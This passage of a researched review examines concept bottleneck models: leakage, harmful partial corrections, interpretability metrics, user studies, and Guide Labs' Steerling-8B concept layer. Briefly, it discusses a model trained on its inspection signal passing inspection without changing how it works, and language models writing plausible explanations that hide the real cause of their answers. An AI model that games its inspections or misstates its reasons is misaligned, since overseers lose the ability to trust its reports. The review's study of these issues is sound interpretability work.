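| Birds identified correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept accuracy (AUC) | 93.9% | 93.7% |

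The hybrid also did better than the CBM after a program corrected the concepts. The two models' label predictors gave their largest weights to mostly the same features. On average, 4.3 of the top five for each species matched, compared with 4.5 between two CBMs trained from different starting points. In a hybrid trained without the extra term, only two of the five matched. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore asks in what sense the leaky model is less interpretable, and argues that critics who don't define interpretability are making an untestable claim.

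The argument is strong for a user who mainly wants correct answers, since a bird identifier that is wrong more than half the time isn't much help, however clear its reasons. The comparison of weights is less convincing, because five hundred small weights can together outweigh five large ones, and the accuracy gap suggests that they often do. The hybrid identified about a quarter more of the birds than the CBM did with the same 22 concepts, so in many of those cases something the user can't see must have decided the answer.

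The paper also argues that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse explaining why a bird belongs to a species with explaining why the model predicted that species. Twenty-two concepts can't fully explain why a bird is a Savannah sparrow. But if a strict CBM wrongly predicts "Le Conte's", its scores and weights fully explain that prediction, except for how the encoder produced the scores. A user who wants to know why the model made a mistake needs the second kind of explanation.

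Users can see how unnamed information affects an answer only if the model keeps it separate from the named concepts. In a hybrid with a linear label predictor, the display could include a row for everything unnamed. The three named concepts in the original sparrow table added up to −1.3. If unnamed units contributed +2.5, the total would be +1.2 and the answer would be Savannah. The extra row would show the user that the named concepts alone would have given the other answer. No display can separate out information hidden in the decimals of the "white throat" score. A developer who accepts some leakage should therefore keep it out of the named scores and show how much it contributes.

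### Harmful corrections

The defence assumes that well-trained leaky models remain safe to edit. A later paper, with Espinosa Zarlenga among its authors, found that the two conditions don't guarantee this. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

harm(S) = average error after correcting S − average error before.

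They prove that harm can be arbitrarily large even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. As in the sparrow example, correcting one of two errors that cancel out can make the prediction wrong, but here the user can't see the other error. Suppose a knee model tends to miss small bone spurs, and one of its unnamed units has learned to add one grade to compensate. The model gives the right grade, 2, for a knee whose spurs it missed. When a radiologist correctly marks the spurs as present, the model adds a grade for them while the unnamed unit still adds its own, so the grade rises to 3.

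The extra training term doesn't reliably prevent this, because it covers only the case where every concept is correct, and real users correct a few concepts and leave the rest. In experiments, Verghese and colleagues found that the term reduced harm after a full set of corrections, but partial corrections often still did harm. The harm tended to be greater in models with less complete concept lists. They therefore added a second term that penalises the model whenever one more correction increases its error. Using both terms made harmful corrections much rarer and their harm much smaller, with little effect on the accuracy of concepts or answers.

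Training a model so that corrections rarely hurt makes the controls safer to use, but users still can't tell what a score contains or how much of the answer comes from elsewhere. Leakage also doesn't explain every failed edit. The clinicians whose corrections didn't improve the dermatology model were using a label predictor trained on exact 0s and 1s, which had little chance to learn from information hidden in decimal scores.

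### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy for leakage is to round every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches the label predictor. In the white-throat example, both birds would then score 1, so the model could only guess, as it should. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested rounding on artificial data whose concepts revealed nothing about the answer. The model was highly accurate with ordinary scores, but rounding them reduced its accuracy to about 50%, the level of guessing.

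Rounding also discards useful information, since a barely detected throat patch (0.51) and an obvious one (0.99) both become 1. The 2022 paper recovers some of it by running the encoder many times with random parts switched off, rounding each time and averaging the results. A concept that scores near 0.5 then rounds to 1 in some runs and 0 in others.

Researchers disagree about whether rounding removes leakage entirely. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats models with rounded scores and separately trained concepts as free of leakage by definition. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a lot about the data. Eight yes-or-no values are enough to give each of 200 species its own code, and the usual bird model has 112. Rounding therefore removes the information hidden in the decimals, but it doesn't stop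 an encoder from recognising the species first and then filling in that species' typical concepts.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes another approach, which is to train the model so that each concept's internal representation is predictable from that concept alone, leaving little room for other information. A model that succeeds at this will lose accuracy whenever the concept list is incomplete, for the reason Espinosa Zarlenga gives.

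Tapli and colleagues repaired their linear models by adding a non-linear step to the encoder. Accuracy with irrelevant concepts then fell by about 25 points on the 100-class ImageNet task, so the choice of concepts now mattered. But accuracy was still far above the 1% expected from guessing, and the researchers say their models need further checks for leakage. The repair also lowered accuracy with sensible concepts.

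| | 100-class ImageNet | Scenes (Places365) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier on the same vision network | 91.3% | 47.3% |
| Non-linear CBM | 82.3% | 33.6% |
| Non-linear CBM trained to imitate the standard classifier | 85.5% | 35.4% |

Training the CBM to imitate the standard classifier recovered about a third of the loss on the first task and an eighth on the second. It could also bring leakage back, because it rewards the CBM for matching a model that never used the concepts.

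Schrodi and colleagues built a model that selects a few concepts for each image, with a small loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, it used an average of 21 out of 3,000 concepts and classified 79.0% of images correctly, compared with 80.9% for the original network. However, its concepts were unnamed patterns inside that network. *AnyBottle* recommends that people check the names given to such patterns, and warns that a model can use even a well-named concept for the wrong reason. A person can realistically do that checking for a few dozen concepts.

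Restricting the encoder to small patches has one of the largest drawbacks of any remedy, given the fall from 72% to 43% in the bird audit. Labelling every picture separately should make the scores match their names more closely, but it requires the expert time that machine labels were meant to save.

### Compared with explanations of a standard network

Explanations added to a standard network after training can misdescribe it, as Ramaswamy and colleagues found with the hockey arena. Another common method shows attention weights, which indicate how strongly a network draws on each part of its input. Espinosa Zarlenga notes strong evidence that these weights don't, in general, faithfully reflect how a model reaches its decision.

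When an explanation is attached to a standard network, the user has to trust both that the concept names are accurate and that the explanation reflects how the network calculated its prediction. A strict concept bottleneck model with a linear label predictor removes the second concern, because its prediction is a weighted sum of the displayed concepts. Hybrids and concept embedding models lose much of this advantage because their predictions also depend on information the user isn't shown.

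The concept-based model's advantage also ends at the concept scores. To find out why an encoder scored "white throat" at 0.62, researchers use the same heat maps they would use on a standard network, and they are just as unsure whether to trust them. Covering part of the picture is a better test. If the "white throat" score hardly changes when the throat is hidden, the model was relying on something else. Schrodi and colleagues checked a concept this way by removing the blade from a picture of a chainsaw, and the score for the matching pattern dropped sharply.

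The same test also shows whether a standard network's answer depends on the throat. Users could run it themselves if the software let them hide parts of the image. Nguyen and colleagues tested a steerable bird classifier that allowed something similar, but found no clear gain in accuracy.

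## Can automatic scores stand in for tests with people?

Automatic scores can expose a poor set of concepts, but they can't replace tests with people. Most scores in papers on concept bottleneck models (CBMs) measure how often the model is right and how short its list of concepts is. Two papers from 2026 each checked a score against people's judgements of how convincing a list of concepts was, but a list can be convincing without helping anyone understand the model.

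### What most papers report

According to *CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026), the standard measure is task accuracy. Papers add concept accuracy when they have concept labels to compare with, and many show a few example images with the concepts that contributed most. Some also report sparsity, the share of concepts that are inactive for a given image.

A model can have high task accuracy with bad concepts, as the linear models trained on random strings did. Debole and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies a celebrity as male because it wrongly detects a necktie, so its explanation is wrong even if its answer is right.

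Concept accuracy does not reliably solve this problem because it is misleading when most concepts are absent, as it was for the blackjack model that misidentified its cards. Suppose a photograph of a sparrow shows ten of the 100 concepts on a model's list. The table compares four invented models.

| | Concepts marked present | Of those, really present | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 90% |
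| Model B | 10 | 5 | 90% |
| Model C | 20 | 10 | 90% |
| Model D | 3 | 0 | 87% |

Model A detects nothing and still scores 90%, because 90 of the 100 concepts are absent. Model C detects all ten visible concepts but also scores 90%, because it wrongly detects ten others. A user of Model D would see three concepts, all of them wrong, yet the paper could report 87% concept accuracy.

Something similar happens with real models. In *Clarity*, Panousis and Marcos (2026) compared twelve versions of a bird classifier on the CUB photographs, using all 312 original attributes. Their figures imply that only about a tenth of the attributes are present in a typical photograph, so a model that marked everything absent would score about 90%. The best of the twelve scored 90.2%. Two others scored 88.2% and 89.6%, but their precision, the share of attributes marked present that were correct, was 17.5% and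 47.4% respectively.

Debole and colleagues use AUC because rare concepts don't inflate it. On the CUB attributes, Panousis and Marcos found that scores from a vision-language model had an AUC of only 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier built on those scores still identified 83.2% of the birds.

Sparsity has a different weakness, because it measures how many concepts a model uses but not whether they are correct. Panousis and Marcos made two models keep exactly 32 concepts per photograph, so both had a sparsity of 0.90. The model that learned its concepts from human labels had a precision of 55%, while the one that took them from a vision-language model had a precision of 17%. A user would get an equally short list from each, but most of the second list would be wrong.

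Example images are the easiest kind of evidence to follow and to cherry-pick. *Concepts from Representations*, which describes a CBM called PCBM-ReD, shows explanations only for images that the model classified correctly. Even among these, the top concepts for one Tibetan terrier include both "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes" and "a black dog with a short snout".

### Combining the scores

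Panousis and Marcos propose a single measure, Clarity, which is the harmonic mean of sparsity, precision and task accuracy:

Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy).

A harmonic mean stays close to the smallest of the values it averages, so high accuracy can't make up for wrong concepts. The table shows this for two of the bird models, both of which can switch concepts on or off for each photograph. The concept counts are estimates from the published averages.

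| | Concepts from a vision-language model | Concepts learned from human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | 83.2% | 77.5% |
| Sparsity | 0.837 | 0.966 |
| Precision | 0.153 | 0.538 |
| Concepts marked present, out of 312 | about 51 | about 11 |
| Of those, correct | about 8 | about 6 |
| Ordinary average of the three scores | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Clarity | 0.34 | 0.72 |

The first model's Clarity is 3 / (1.19 + 6.54 + 1.20) = 0.34, although the paper lists 0.33. The second model's is 3 / (1.04 + 1.86 + 1.29) = 0.72. The largest term in the first sum, 6.54, comes from the model's low precision. Doubling that precision would raise the model's Clarity to 0.53, but it would stay at 0.34 if the model only improved to classify every bird correctly.

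A developer choosing by task accuracy would pick the first model, whose users would have to find about eight correct concepts among 51. Its precision of 15% is not much better than the roughly 10% expected from picking attributes at random. Choosing by clarity would lead to the second model, which does have the more believable explanations.

Clarity depends on the cut-off score above which a concept counts as present, which users never see. For an ordinary CBM, a very low cut-off gave 81% task accuracy, 11% precision and a Clarity of 0.19. A cut-off of 0.5 gave 62% accuracy, 65% precision and a Clarity of 0.63. Panousis and Marcos choose the cut-off that gives each model its highest Clarity. This is fair for comparing models, but developers may use a different one in practice.

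They also tested three published designs, two of which had a precision of 10–11%, no better than chance. However, the researchers had replaced those designs' own concept lists with the bird attributes, and they acknowledge that the designs may not work best this way.

Measuring clarity requires concept labels for each image, which are rare outside a few research datasets. Clarity can also miss leakage, when concept scores are correct but their exact values carry information beyond the concept itself.

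### What 50 people judged

Panousis and Marcos recruited 50 people online, with no expertise required, to test whether Clarity matches human judgement. Each person looked at 30 cases from the bird models. Each case showed up to 70 concepts that the model had marked present, in green if they supported its answer and red if they counted against it. Participants then rated whether they thought the model had classified the bird correctly, from "almost sure it's WRONG" (−2) to "almost sure it's RIGHT" (+2). The researchers called a model's average rating its trust score and compared it with the automatic measures.

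| Measure | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.97 |
| Geometric mean of the same three scores | 0.97 |
| Precision alone | 0.94 |
| Ordinary average of the three scores | 0.91 |
| Sparsity alone | 0.63 |
| Task accuracy alone | −0.47 |

A correlation of 0.97 is extremely high, but it is based on only eight models. The appendix describes 100 photographs and 800 photograph-model pairs, which implies eight models, and the published p-values are also consistent with eight data points. With so few models, Clarity's lead over precision alone means little.

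The eight models also fall into two groups. Models with concepts learned from human labels had an average Clarity of 0.56 and an average trust score of 0.79, compared with 0.25 and −0.03 for models with concepts from a vision-language model. Any measure that separated these two groups would correlate strongly with trust. The study is therefore good evidence that people find explanations with mostly correct concepts more convincing, but weak evidence for the specific formula used to calculate Clarity.

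The negative correlation for task accuracy could be chance (p = 0.24), but it also has a plausible explanation. Participants saw only which concepts a model had marked, not how accurate it was. The vision-language versions could identify birds very well from concepts that were mostly wrong, and people who saw those concepts doubted the answers. In the main comparison, these versions got 59% to 83% of the answers right, so an average rating near zero means that people were unsure about models that were usually right.

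The paper doesn't report how often participants' judgements were correct. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases. One group rates its right answers +1.5 and its wrong answers −2, and another rates everything +0.8. Both groups have an average trust score of 0.8, but only the first can tell right answers from wrong ones. Panousis and Marcos conclude that users can't reliably judge whether a low-Clarity model is correct. That may be true, and they could probably test it with their data, but not with an average trust score.

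### Which explanation people prefer

Karadag and colleagues wanted a score that works without concept labels, so they started from people's preferences. They used three CBMs to explain 100 images from each of three collections (birds, everyday objects and scenes). Annotators, mostly students, compared the explanations in pairs. They saw the image, the correct answer, and each model's answer and top five concepts, then chose the more useful explanation or rated the two equally good or equally bad. Three people judged each of the 900 pairs, giving 2,700 judgements.

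All three people agreed on 31.4% of the pairs, counting both kinds of tie as the same answer. Two of the three agreed on another 56.4%, and each person gave a different answer on the remaining 12.1%. If they had chosen at random between the two explanations and a tie, all three would have agreed about 11% of the time. People's preferences therefore overlap somewhat, but for most pairs the three did not all prefer the same explanation.

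The researchers then had five small multimodal models, which accept images and text, rate each explanation from 1 to 9, and added up the ratings. When most annotators preferred one of two explanations, the totals ranked the pair the same way 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the annotators were unanimous, the totals matched their choice 83.3% of the time. With ties included, the totals matched 56.9% of human judgements, compared with 34.9% for guessing.

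The 70.7% is better than it looks, because people also disagree with each other. Based on the published counts, an individual annotator agreed with the majority preference about 80% of the time, and even that figure is inflated because each person's own vote counted towards the majority. But the researchers tried three rating scales and two ways of combining the ratings, then reported the combination that best fitted the same human data, so the 70.7% would probably be slightly lower on a new set of images.

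When the AI judges compared two explanations directly, swapping the order also changed their choice in 17% to 33% of cases, depending on the judge. Rating each explanation separately avoids this problem.

The panel's ranking differs sharply from a ranking by accuracy. On everyday objects, V2C-CBM had the highest accuracy of five models (84.1%) but the lowest explanation score (0.37 out of 1). CaBM, which writes a caption for the image and classifies the caption, had the highest explanation score (0.74) but an accuracy of 75.1%. Neither model was in the human study, so their explanation scores come only from the AI panel. Three of the benchmark's five authors also helped develop CaBM, which came first on both collections where they tested it. The result may still be right, but this overlap makes an independent check more important.

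A high score means that an explanation looks plausible. The AI judges' instructions include a criterion called "faithfulness", but the judges use it to rate whether the concept weights are plausible, and they have no access to the model's workings. The display also rescales the top five contributions to add up to 100%, even if hundreds of other concepts contributed more in total. Annotators also saw the correct answer, which a real user wouldn't have. Karadag and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings measure relative preference and don't prove that the best-ranked explanation is faithful.

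### Short questionnaires

Many papers that introduce a new method include a small survey instead, like the one with 39 responses in *Concepts from Representations*. Each volunteer saw ten images, each with the model's answer and top concepts, and rated three statements from 1 to 5: that the concepts are visible features, faithfully describe the image, and have a clear causal relationship with the answer.

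The survey compared PCBM-ReD with a version without one filtering step and with LaBo, an older CBM whose concepts come from a language model without access to the images. PCBM-ReD got the best ratings overall, and the differences were statistically significant, though LaBo was rated higher on photographs of food.

Volunteers in surveys like this can spot useless concepts. One explanation on the sample form justifies the answer "foxglove" partly with "used in medicinal teas and tinctures", which nobody can see in a photograph. But volunteers can't observe what caused the model's answer, so when they rate the third statement, they can only judge whether the concepts would plausibly point to a foxglove.

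The volunteers also saw only a small part of what the model used. The sample form lists three concepts per image, but the researchers considered no fewer than 650 for representing an image, according to the appendix.

### AI models in place of participants

Simulatability tests are very cheap when AI models take the place of people. *ConSim* reports that its largest experiment, with 24,560 combinations of settings, cost about seven dollars.

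*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one user study with seven language models and reached most of the original conclusions, although the results varied between models. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) checked whether 14 newer models ranked the explanations from five earlier studies in the same order as people did. None of those five studies was on CBMs.

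In one of those studies, 70 healthcare professionals had used three types of explanation to improve a classifier. Twelve of the 14 AI models produced a ranking that correlated positively with the human one, but the correlation was clearly above zero for only five. About seven of the 14 would have had a positive correlation by guessing, because three of the six possible orders of three explanations correlate positively with any given ranking. Kenny and colleagues recommend using AI participants to supplement user testing, not replace it.

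With concept explanations, a language model may also take a shortcut by doing the task itself and largely ignoring the concepts, as Poché and colleagues suspected. *ConSim* tried to prevent this by replacing the answer names with labels such as "Class_0", so that the language model would have to learn from the explanations what each label meant.

Poché and colleagues tested this remedy with a deliberately empty explanation, in which the only concept for each answer was the answer's own name. For example, the concept for "Class_0" was "surgeon". This explanation reveals nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons, but it beat every real concept method because it showed which label was which. A method can therefore score well in this test just by revealing what the labels mean. The language models were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and larger ones may make better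 use of explanations.

### Do better scores lead to better understanding?

Studies of other kinds of explanation suggest that improving an automatic score often does little to help people. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people explanations that were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct, in an artificial task where prior knowledge couldn't help. Some of these differences had no measurable effect on how well people understood the model.

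*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) examined explanations that divide credit for a prediction among the input features. None of the standard scores was associated with higher ratings of clarity or confidence from the analysts who used the explanations, and analysts were less confident with sparser explanations. Fewer concepts may therefore not always be better, although a list of 11 is surely easier to check than a list of 51. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), automatic scores for explanations of the form "the answer would change if this input changed" matched people's ratings only weakly, and combining several scores didn't reliably help.

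Even a perfect concept score wouldn't show whether a CBM is more interpretable than a standard deep network, because the standard network has no concept layer to score for concept precision, concept sparsity or Clarity. The preference benchmark accepts only lists of concepts, and the PCBM-ReD survey compared concept-based models with each other. Of the usual measures, only task accuracy applies to both kinds of model, and it doesn't measure interpretability.

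Automatic scores are more useful for deciding which models are worth testing with people. If five out of six displayed concepts are wrong, a developer can fix that before recruiting participants.

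## Do concept layers make language models understandable to their users?

A concept layer makes it possible to calculate how much each topic raised or lowered the score of every word a language model writes. It is much less clear whether this helps users. Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable AI, found that people consider its model's concept names fitting, but it hasn't reported whether the concepts help anyone predict, check or correct the model. Unlike most image classifiers, an ordinary chatbot can also explain its answers in words, which gives users an alternative to concept layers.

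Guide Labs released its model, Steerling-8B, in February 2026 with about eight billion adjustable weights. The company's *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the fullest account of the model, and all the Steerling results below come from the company.

### Inside the concept layer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position in the text, its layers compute a long list of numbers called the hidden state. A final step uses this list to score every token in the vocabulary, and a higher score makes a token more likely. Most language models write one token at a time. Steerling starts with a block of blanks and fills them in over several steps, but it scores the candidates for each blank in the same way.

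The concept layer sits just before the final step and splits the hidden state into three parts:

hidden state = named concepts + discovered concepts + remainder.

The 33,732 named concepts are mostly topics, plus about 80 tones and a few other categories. Steerling learns to detect them from labelled text. The 101,196 discovered concepts are unnamed patterns it finds on its own during training. The remainder is whatever neither set of concepts captures.

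Each concept has a fixed direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the hidden state, and an activation between 0 and 1. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, give the formula for its effect on a word:

contribution = activation × (concept's direction · word's weights).

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The example below uses invented numbers for the word "deposit" in a sentence about a landlord.

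| Part of the hidden state | Activation | Effect on "deposit" at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant-landlord law (named) | 0.9 | +2.0 | +1.8 |
| Retail shopping (named) | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| A discovered concept | 0.6 | +1.5 | +0.9 |
| Remainder | | | +0.4 |
| Total score | | | +3.0 |

If "dog" scores 1.0, the model is about 7.4 times as likely to write "deposit" as "dog" (e^(3.0 − 1.0)). Setting the landlord concept to zero lowers the score for "deposit" to 1.2. If the concept had no effect on "dog", the model is then only about 1.2 times as likely to write "deposit" (e^(1.2 − 1.0)). As with the sparrow model, anyone with the table can work this out before making the edit.

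The table adds up exactly for any set of concepts, however bad, because the remainder makes up the difference. A developer could attach thousands of random directions to a standard language model, call the rest "remainder", and get an equally exact sum. Guide Labs warns that the breakdown could be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous" if the remainder accounted for most of the sum. To reduce this risk, it randomly drops the remainder during training and trains the discovered concepts to account for as much of the remainder as possible.

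### How much runs through the concepts

In the finished model, named and discovered concepts together account for 87.6% of the contributions to word scores, and the remainder accounts for 12.4%. The published figure doesn't separate named concepts from discovered ones, so the share from concepts with human-approved meanings could be much smaller.

The measure also adds up the sizes of the three parts regardless of sign, so it does not account for contributions that cancel out. Suppose the named concepts contribute +5 to a word's score, the discovered concepts −5 and the remainder +1. The concepts' share is 91% (10/11), but the two sets of concepts cancel out, and the final score of +1 equals the remainder's contribution.

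Removing the remainder is a more direct test. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model's announcement, reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Training without a remainder from the start worked worse. A smaller model trained this way levelled off at about 31% accuracy on a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a passage, compared with 36% for the version with a remainder. Because of this loss, Guide Labs kept a remainder in the released model, although Ismail and colleagues had described a design without one in December 2025.

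Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) explains that researchers name the discovered concepts afterwards, by listing the words most strongly linked to each one and looking for a theme. They found concepts for British spellings, for "you" in six languages and for broken characters. On an automatic measure of coherence, most discovered concepts scored around 0.20–0.30, and most concepts named in advance scored around 0.35–0.45. Naming concepts from lists of words involves the same guesswork as naming the patterns that a sparse autoencoder finds in a standard network, although Steerling's concepts are at least part of the model's calculation.

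### What a user would see

Steerling uses up to 32 named and 128 discovered concepts for each token. A paragraph of 100 tokens could therefore have 16,000 concept contributions, too many to read in practice. In the scene study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, people took 46 seconds to check 32 concepts against one photograph.

Guide Labs adds up each concept's contributions over a passage and lists the largest. In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and the model recommends diversifying. The top concepts for the passage are "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets", "Retail Speculative Trading", "Small Number Representations" and "Second-Person Address".

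The listed concepts did raise the scores of the words in the passage, but someone who has read the answer already knows that it is about investing and risk. The list doesn't show why the model recommends diversifying or whether it would give different advice to someone with different savings. "Investing and Capital Markets" names the subject of the conversation but isn't evidence for the advice in the way that "striped chest" is evidence for a species. Guide Labs acknowledges that its concepts mostly describe what a text is about, and presents this as a first choice that later models could improve on.

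A list of topics would be more useful when one of them doesn't belong. If "Retail Speculative Trading" ranked highly in an answer about a child's fever, a user would have good reason to doubt the answer. Guide Labs hasn't reported how often wrong answers come with an out-of-place topic like this.

The labels used to train the concepts are also imprecise. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, software sorted about 14 million distinct tags into clusters, and a language model named each cluster. A smaller model then labelled the whole training text. When an AI judge rated those labels on new passages from 1 to 5, the average was 2.94, where 3 means "moderately present". The labels apply to whole passages rather than to single words, and the main training step only requires a concept to become active somewhere in the passage. In a sentence about Alice and ice cream, "dessert" could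 meet that requirement by becoming active at the word "Alice".

### What the concept layer costs

Across seven benchmarks, Steerling averaged 51.6%, compared with 57.8% for six open models of similar size that each had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. This fits Guide Labs' statement that Steerling is within about 10% of the six models' average, but their scores varied widely. Steerling beat LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) and was far behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it scored 46.4%, while the four strongest models scored 64% to 66%.

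These comparisons can't show how much the concept layer itself reduces performance, because the models also differ in training data and compute. Guide Labs made a fairer comparison by training small models with and without the layer on the same data. The layer made them slightly worse at predicting text, and the gap didn't grow with scale. However, the largest of these training runs used less than a hundredth of Steerling's compute, and there is no matching model without the layer at Steerling's full size.

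For most users, the performance loss from choosing Steerling is greater than 10%, because their alternative is a leading chatbot rather than another small open model.

### Raising and suppressing concepts

Users of an image CBM correct a score when the model has misread the picture. In a language model, users usually edit a concept to change what the model writes about. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) gives the model the opening "Things to know before you start". Without any edits, the model continues by explaining how to install a computer game. Raising a concept such as tenant-landlord law is meant to make it continue the same opening with text on that subject.

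To raise a concept, the software adds the concept's direction to the hidden state at every blank, in one of the model's earlier layers and every layer after it. Those layers do more than sum the altered values, so the contribution table can't predict the result exactly, although it can when someone sets an activation to zero in the concept layer.

Subtracting a concept to suppress it lowers the scores of words the concept had raised, but also raises the scores of words it had lowered. When the developers subtracted a concept for publishing, "ISBN" and "Penguin" became less likely, but "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely. They corrected this side effect by subtracting the concept only from the scores it had raised.

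Guide Labs tested steering on 72 randomly chosen concepts. An AI judge scored how clearly each text expressed the concept and how well it read, each on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores.

| | Concept expressed | Text quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before final training: no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Before final training: concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
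| Before final training: concept raised | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After final training: concept raised | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Describing the concept in the prompt worked about as well as raising it in the finished model, even though the prompted version had less training. The prompted texts expressed the concept less strongly but read much better. Anyone can write a prompt, but to raise a concept, a user must find the right one among 33,732 and choose how strongly to apply it.

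Steering worked poorly at first. Roughly a third of the less common concepts never became active at any strength. Guide Labs attributes this to the model never having encountered artificially raised concepts in training, so it added four short training phases that taught the model to activate a raised concept and write words associated with it. This made steering more reliable, but it also made successful steering weaker evidence of how the model normally writes. If raising the landlord concept makes the model write "tenant" and "lease", that may be a result of the added training, and it doesn't show that the concept drives the model's unedited answers.

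Suppressing concepts may be more valuable to companies than to individual users. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes tracing a harmful output, such as instructions for making explosives, to the concepts behind it and suppressing those concepts without retraining the model. A company could do this once for all its users, who wouldn't need to understand the concepts.

### Do the names fit?

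Guide Labs' study with people tested the concept library. For each concept, the researchers listed the words that are unusually common in passages with that label, using the ratio

lift = how often the word occurs in those passages / how often it occurs overall.

Nine people looked at such lists for 100 concepts, wrote a name for each, and rated how clearly the words formed a recognisable concept. Of their ratings, 55% were 4 or 5 out of 5, and 17% were 1 or 2, meaning the words looked incoherent or noisy.

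Eight people then rated how well various names fitted the lists for 34 of the concepts. They didn't know where the names came from, and nobody rated a name they had written.

| Source of the name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Guide Labs' system | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| A concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in the subject catalogue | 2.08 |

The system's names were at least as good as people's, and the low scores for the wrong names show that participants didn't just approve anything plausible. This is good evidence that a language model can name a group of related words, although the 34 concepts tested are only 0.1% of the library.

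The study is not evidence that people understand Steerling. Its word lists came from labelled passages rather than from the model's output or calculations, so Guide Labs could have run the same study before training the model. Participants never saw an answer from Steerling, predicted what it would write, looked for mistakes or edited a concept.

Another test does concern the trained model. An AI judge rated how well the words that each concept favours in Steerling matched the concept's name. The average was 3.77 out of 5, where 3 means that many words are off topic and 4 means that most fit. That is a reasonable match, but people didn't make the ratings.

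Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that concept-based models become more interpretable as they grow. It uses four automatic scores: how accurately the model detects concepts, how separate the named and discovered parts are, how much of the output runs through both, and how well the words each concept favours match its name. Larger training budgets improved all four. None of them measures what a user can do with the model, and a larger model could improve on all of them while still listing 160 concepts per token.

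In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2025) built text classifiers whose answers are weighted sums of concept scores, and a text generator that combines a few named concepts with an unnamed part. Crowdworkers rated how well the texts that most strongly activated a concept in a classifier matched the concept's name. Others compared two models' explanations for an answer and chose the better one.

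The first task tests the model more directly than Guide Labs' study did, because the model's own activations determined which texts people saw. But the texts with the highest activations are the easiest cases, and a concept can fit them while being unreliable on ordinary texts. The second task measures preference. As in Guide Labs' study, nobody had to predict the model's answers or the effect of an edit.

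### Do the concepts drive the answers?

Soon after Steerling's release, simulus, a user of the forum LessWrong, questioned whether its concepts explain anything, objecting in *simulus shortform* that Guide Labs trains the concept activations to match labels. The post calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signal people use to inspect it. A model trained this way may learn to pass the inspection without changing how it works. In Steerling's case, the right concepts might activate without affecting its decisions.

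Guide Labs' technical report doesn't mention the post, but it sets out five conditions for a faithful explanation that together amount to an answer.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Nativeness | The concepts are part of the calculation that produces the output |
| Agreement | The stated contributions predict what happens after an edit |
| Validity | Training has prepared the model for that kind of edit |
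| Interpretation | Each name accurately describes what its concept contains |
| Coverage | The concepts account for enough of the output, and the rest is reported |

The first two conditions rule out the objection if it is taken literally. Steerling scores a word by adding up numbers that include each concept's activation, so the activation can't be just a label separate from the computation. Changing the activation in the concept layer, with everything else held fixed, changes the score by exactly the stated amount.

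A weaker form of the objection still holds, because an activation can affect the output even if its name misdescribes it. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender, the same kind of leakage that researchers found in image models. Guide Labs mainly guards against this by replacing the model's activations with the correct labels for part of training, so that the final step learns what the labels alone can contribute. It phases this out by the end of training, when the model has to work with its own activations. None of Guide Labs' four automatic scores directly measures leakage from unnamed information into a named concept.

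The concept layer also comes after all 32 of the model's ordinary layers. Suppose a user asks whether two drugs are safe to take together. The earlier layers may compute the answer "no" in a way nobody can follow, and the concept layer then shows "drug interactions" contributing to the words of the answer. The concept affects which words appear, but the reason for the "no" is in the earlier layers. Guide Labs states that its conditions apply only to specific questions about the output and don't make the whole model understandable.

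### Explanations in words

A chatbot built on a standard network can explain its answers, but comparisons with CBMs usually assume that a standard network gives only an answer. A user can ask a chatbot why it recommends diversifying and get a paragraph about market crashes and single companies failing. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Unlike a ranked list of topics, these explanations address the user's actual question, and the user can ask follow-up questions.

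Nothing forces a language model's written explanation to match the calculation behind its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models example questions in which the correct option was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose "(A)" for new questions too, and wrote plausible reasons that didn't mention the pattern.

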